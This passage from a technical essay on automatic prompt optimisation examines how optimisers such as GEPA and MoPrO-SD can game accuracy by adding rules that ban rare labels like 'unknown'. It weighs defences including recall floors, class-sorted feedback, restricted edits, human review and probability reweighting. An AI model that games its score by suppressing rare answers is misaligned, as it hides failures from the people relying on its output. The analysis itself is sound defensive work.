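The firm could instead keep accuracy as the score and reject any prompt whose recall on some class falls below a set floor. With a floor of 60% for "unknown", the prompt with the ban fails. The original, hesitant and selective prompts pass, and the selective one has the highest accuracy of the three. The hesitant prompt gains nothing from its extra recall, so this rule resists both exploits. The customer-service version of GEPA described earlier used a similar rule to reject prompts that lowered the score on any one skill.

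A recall floor is more reliable when the test set contains more rare cases. With five unanswerable questions, a 60% floor means getting at least three right. A prompt with a true recall of 80% would fail this about 6% of the time, and one with a true recall of 30% would pass about 16% of the time. With 20 such questions and a floor of 12, those rates fall to about 1% and 0.5%. An optimiser that tries dozens of prompts has many chances to find a bad one that passes the smaller test by luck.

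A recall floor isn't an average of per-example scores, so practitioners usually have to apply it after the search ends. DSPy's version of GEPA can record every candidate prompt's score on every validation question. If each score only marks an answer right or wrong, the practitioner can calculate each candidate's recalls and choose the most accurate candidate above the floor, with no further model calls. Calculating macro-F1 would require the model's answers as well, because it depends on which wrong answers the model gave.

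If the optimiser applies the floor only at the end, it may use its whole search budget refining prompts that ban rare answers, leaving only the original prompt above the floor. Using class weights or error penalties during the search and the floor at the end should reduce that risk. This combination seems sensible but is untested on suppression rules.

### When rare labels matter less

Weighted F1 is defensible where errors on rare labels do little harm. *Prompt Smart, Pay Less* (Choudhari, McIlwraith et al., 2025) compared prompt optimisers at Viator, which sells tours and other travel experiences. The task was to give each of 2,500 products one label from a list that varied by destination, with 12 labels for Maui and 23 for Lisbon.

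They report weighted F1 because a single error can change macro-F1 so much. In one set of Lisbon results, 13 of the 16 labels shown have an average F1 of 84.8%. The other three are bar hopping, iconic sites and Lisbon's hills. A single error gives each of them an F1 of zero, which lowers macro-F1 to 68.9%. Customers use the labels mainly as filters, and most look at the common categories. The blog post *When Better Means Worse* describes the same instability in a task with 113 classes, but adds that macro-F1 at least makes people notice the 49 classes the model ignores.

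However, Choudhari and colleagues used weighted F1 only to report results, while their optimisers selected prompts by macro-F1. The training sets had at most four examples per label. Rome's 14 labels had 52 training products out of a possible 56, so the classes were nearly equal in size and even plain accuracy would have been close to balanced accuracy. Their results are therefore not evidence that weighted F1 is safe to optimise.

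The defence also fails for a label in their own task, "Other Experiences", which covers products from rare or new categories. A product with this label goes to a manager, who decides whether to add a new label to the list. If a prompt led the model to stop using "Other Experiences", weighted F1 would hardly change as long as such products were rare, but the managers would no longer find out about new kinds of tour. Setting a minimum recall for that label would be a simple safeguard.

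MoPrO-SD, a more recent optimiser, also selects prompts by macro-F1. With its most detailed form of feedback, its prompts scored a higher macro-F1 than a hand-written one in 18 of 20 combinations of dataset and model. Sabbaghan and colleagues didn't run the same optimiser with accuracy as the score, so they can't say how much the choice of score contributed.

### Better feedback

Even with a different score, the optimiser model can still propose bans on rare answers, which use up part of the search. Better feedback could make it propose fewer.

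The traced rule began with a critic that didn't know the correct answer, so the obvious step is to supply it. When Melcer and colleagues did this, they typically got softer, more truthful instructions, but those instructions scored lower. Some of the lost accuracy may be what a ban on rare answers gains by giving up the rare cases. Supplying the answers requires no extra labelling if the training examples already have labels.

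In GEPA, the metric can return a written comment with each score, and the optimiser model receives the comment word for word. A comment such as "The correct answer is 'unknown', because no clause mentions animals" would help the model distinguish a justified "unknown" from a premature one. A score alone doesn't show what went wrong. However, someone has to write the reasons down, and the effect of such comments on suppression rules is untested.

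A stronger model may also explain errors better. Sabbaghan and colleagues normally had each model write the feedback on its own errors. When GPT-5 wrote the feedback for the label definitions instead, macro-F1 rose in 17 of 20 combinations, by up to 11.6 points, but fell by 5.8 points in one. Using GPT-5 makes the search more expensive, although the finished prompt still runs on the cheaper model. Sabbaghan and colleagues don't report whether GPT-5 wrote fewer false rules.

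Another suggestion is to show the optimiser model cases in which the rare answer was right. ERGO shows all the correct answers but doesn't test how much they help. DSPy's default for GEPA does the opposite, on the grounds that looking at successes leads to changes in behaviour that already works. That argument is weaker for a rare answer, because banning the answer also changes behaviour that works, and the optimiser model has no evidence of this if it never sees the successes. A practitioner could put at least one correct "unknown" into every batch. In a batch of three, that one example might make "unknown" look common, so the batch should be larger or include the true rate. Larger batches make feedback prompts longer and more expensive. This advice is also untested.

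MoPrO-SD has the best evidence on sorting feedback by class. It divides the prompt into six modules: the task, general guidelines, a definition of each of the three labels, and the output format. It rewrites each label's definition using only errors on examples for which that label was correct. In the worked example, it would revise the definition of "unknown" using the 40 unanswerable questions the model got wrong, and the definitions of "yes" and "no" using the 540 answerable questions the model labelled "unknown". Because the feedback on each label includes only cases where the model should have given that answer but didn't, it gives the optimiser model no reason to forbid the answer.

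Sabbaghan and colleagues compared this with mixing errors from all classes, in three runs per model on one dataset.

| Model | Macro-F1, mixed errors | Macro-F1, errors sorted by class |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS | 65.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral Small | 66.1% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 74.9% | 74.8% |

The gain for Mistral is large compared with the variation between runs. The other gains could be partly luck, though four gains out of five is encouraging. The comparison doesn't include recall for each label, so it doesn't show whether sorting prevents suppression. Sorting could also encourage the opposite exploit, where definitions become too broad, because the feedback on each definition includes only cases it should have covered and never cases it wrongly covered. A ban on a label could still enter through the general guidelines or through a line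 such as "when in doubt, choose 'yes'" in another label's definition.

The easiest measure is to tell the optimiser model, where it is true, that every allowed answer is sometimes correct. This takes only a few words and directly contradicts the claim that led to the logic-puzzle rule, but no experiment here tests it. Choudhari and colleagues included a stronger line in their starting prompt, telling the task model to treat all labels as equally likely, but didn't measure its effect. The labels weren't equally likely, since one covered 26% of the products in Rome, so a model that followed this instruction would overuse the rare ones. It would be better to state the true base rate, as suggested earlier for the leases, provided that the figure also holds in use.

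The firm can put this sentence in a part of the prompt that the optimiser can't edit. Melcer and colleagues kept their formatting instructions fixed this way. The optimiser could write a contradictory line in the part it can edit, so the firm still needs to check the result.

### Restricting what the optimiser may change

Smaller edits leave an optimiser less room to add a ban on rare answers. PrefPO's instruction to change as little as possible was associated with fewer unnecessary restrictions but also a lower pass rate, and its effect on rare answers wasn't tested. MoPrO-SD restricts edits by rewriting one module of the prompt at a time. Compared with rewriting the whole prompt, with ten iterations for each method, this raised macro-F1 by 3.5 points for Mistral, 2.0 for Phi and 1.0 for GPT-OSS. Llama's score was almost unchanged and Gemma's fell by 0.9.

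The modular version used 19.5 million tokens in one run with Mistral, compared with 11.1 million for the whole-prompt version and 0.8 million for running the original prompt on the test set. It also tests the prompt only after all six modules have changed, so you can't tell from the score which edits helped or harmed. Limiting where an edit goes also doesn't limit its content, so the optimiser model could still rewrite the definition of "unknown" as "never use this label" without changing another line.

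Locking that definition would prevent this but lower overall performance. When Sabbaghan and colleagues kept the original definition of "neutral" and optimised everything else, macro-F1 fell for all five models, by between 0.6 and 6.9 points. Locking the definition of "against" lowered Mistral's score by 9.7 points. These figures rest on three runs each, and locking almost any part of Phi's prompt lowered its score, so they may overstate the value of particular definitions. They do suggest that optimisers write useful guidance on when a label applies, and a firm would lose some of that guidance if it forbade all edits that mention "unknown".

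A narrower restriction would let the optimiser explain when "unknown" applies but hold back any new line saying that it never applies. DSPy lets users replace the part of GEPA that proposes instructions, partly so that they can add special constraints. A simple program could run the word search described earlier on each proposal and send matches to a person for review, though nobody has measured how many suppression rules this would catch.

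The person would approve a universal rule only after checking it against the labels. This needn't take long, since DSPy's documentation estimates about 12 rewrites for a medium-sized GEPA run on a program with two prompts and 100 examples, and most teams would need to review only the winner. Human approval is untested as a defence. The indirect evidence for it comes from the sanitisation experiments, where a language model did the editing. The main drawback may be losing the accuracy that a rejected rule would have added.

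### Correcting the answers after prompting

If a model uses "unknown" too freely, a program can lower the probability of that answer without changing the prompt. Suppose the model gives "unknown" a probability of 72% for one lease and 55% for another, with the rest on "yes". Halving the weight of "unknown" and rescaling lowers these to 56% and 38%. The first lease is still "unknown" and the second becomes "yes", whereas banning "unknown" would have changed both to "yes".

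In *COBias and Debias*, Lin and You (2024) developed a method for choosing such weights. COBias is the average difference in recall over all pairs of classes. In the worked example, it would be 11 points for the original prompt and 52 with the ban. COBias alone is easy to game, because a model that is equally bad at every class scores a perfect zero. Lin and You therefore choose weights that reduce both COBias and the overall error rate, with a further term that rewards agreement between predicted and correct classes.

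In one test, Llama-2-13B sorted news articles into four topics and labelled most technology stories as business. Reweighting raised recall on technology from 19% to 84% and lowered it on business from 97% to 85%. Across seven datasets, reweighting raised the model's average accuracy from 59.4% to 69.2% and reduced COBias from 40.5 to 14.3 points. Finding the weights took minutes, and as few as ten labelled examples were enough for some improvement.

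Accuracy doesn't always rise. On a set of biomedical questions with five worked examples in the prompt, it fell from 70.4% to 59.9% as COBias fell from 52.2 to 9.6. The method also needs a probability for every class, which companies don't always provide. Lin and You note that ChatGPT returned only the 20 most likely tokens. The models they tested are old, and a model that reasons at length before answering may put nearly all its probability on one answer, leaving little to reweight. A prompt that bans an answer may also leave that answer with little probability to reweight, so the correction should start from a prompt without a ban.

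This approach has the same weakness as prompt optimisation if accuracy is its only goal. In a follow-up, *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy*, Lin, Wang and You (2025) let the correction depend on both the class and the probability the model gave it. When they minimised only the error rate on a task that sorts drug interactions into five classes, accuracy reached 82.2% and COBias was 39.8. A model that always gave the same answer would get one class entirely right and the other four entirely wrong. Four of the ten pairs of classes would then differ by 100 points, which makes the average 40. The search had almost certainly found corrections that made the model give the most common answer nearly every time, though nobody had written an instruction to do so.

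Adding the balancing terms reduced COBias to 16.4 and accuracy to 52.9%. But one of the three runs ended with a recall of 81% on the "negative" class and between 6% and 13% on the other four, three of which had started above 50%. The averages don't show this drop, but a recall floor would have ruled out that result. On two other tasks, balancing the classes raised accuracy from 92.8% to 94.7% and from 80.6% to 81.5%, so protecting weak classes doesn't always lower accuracy.
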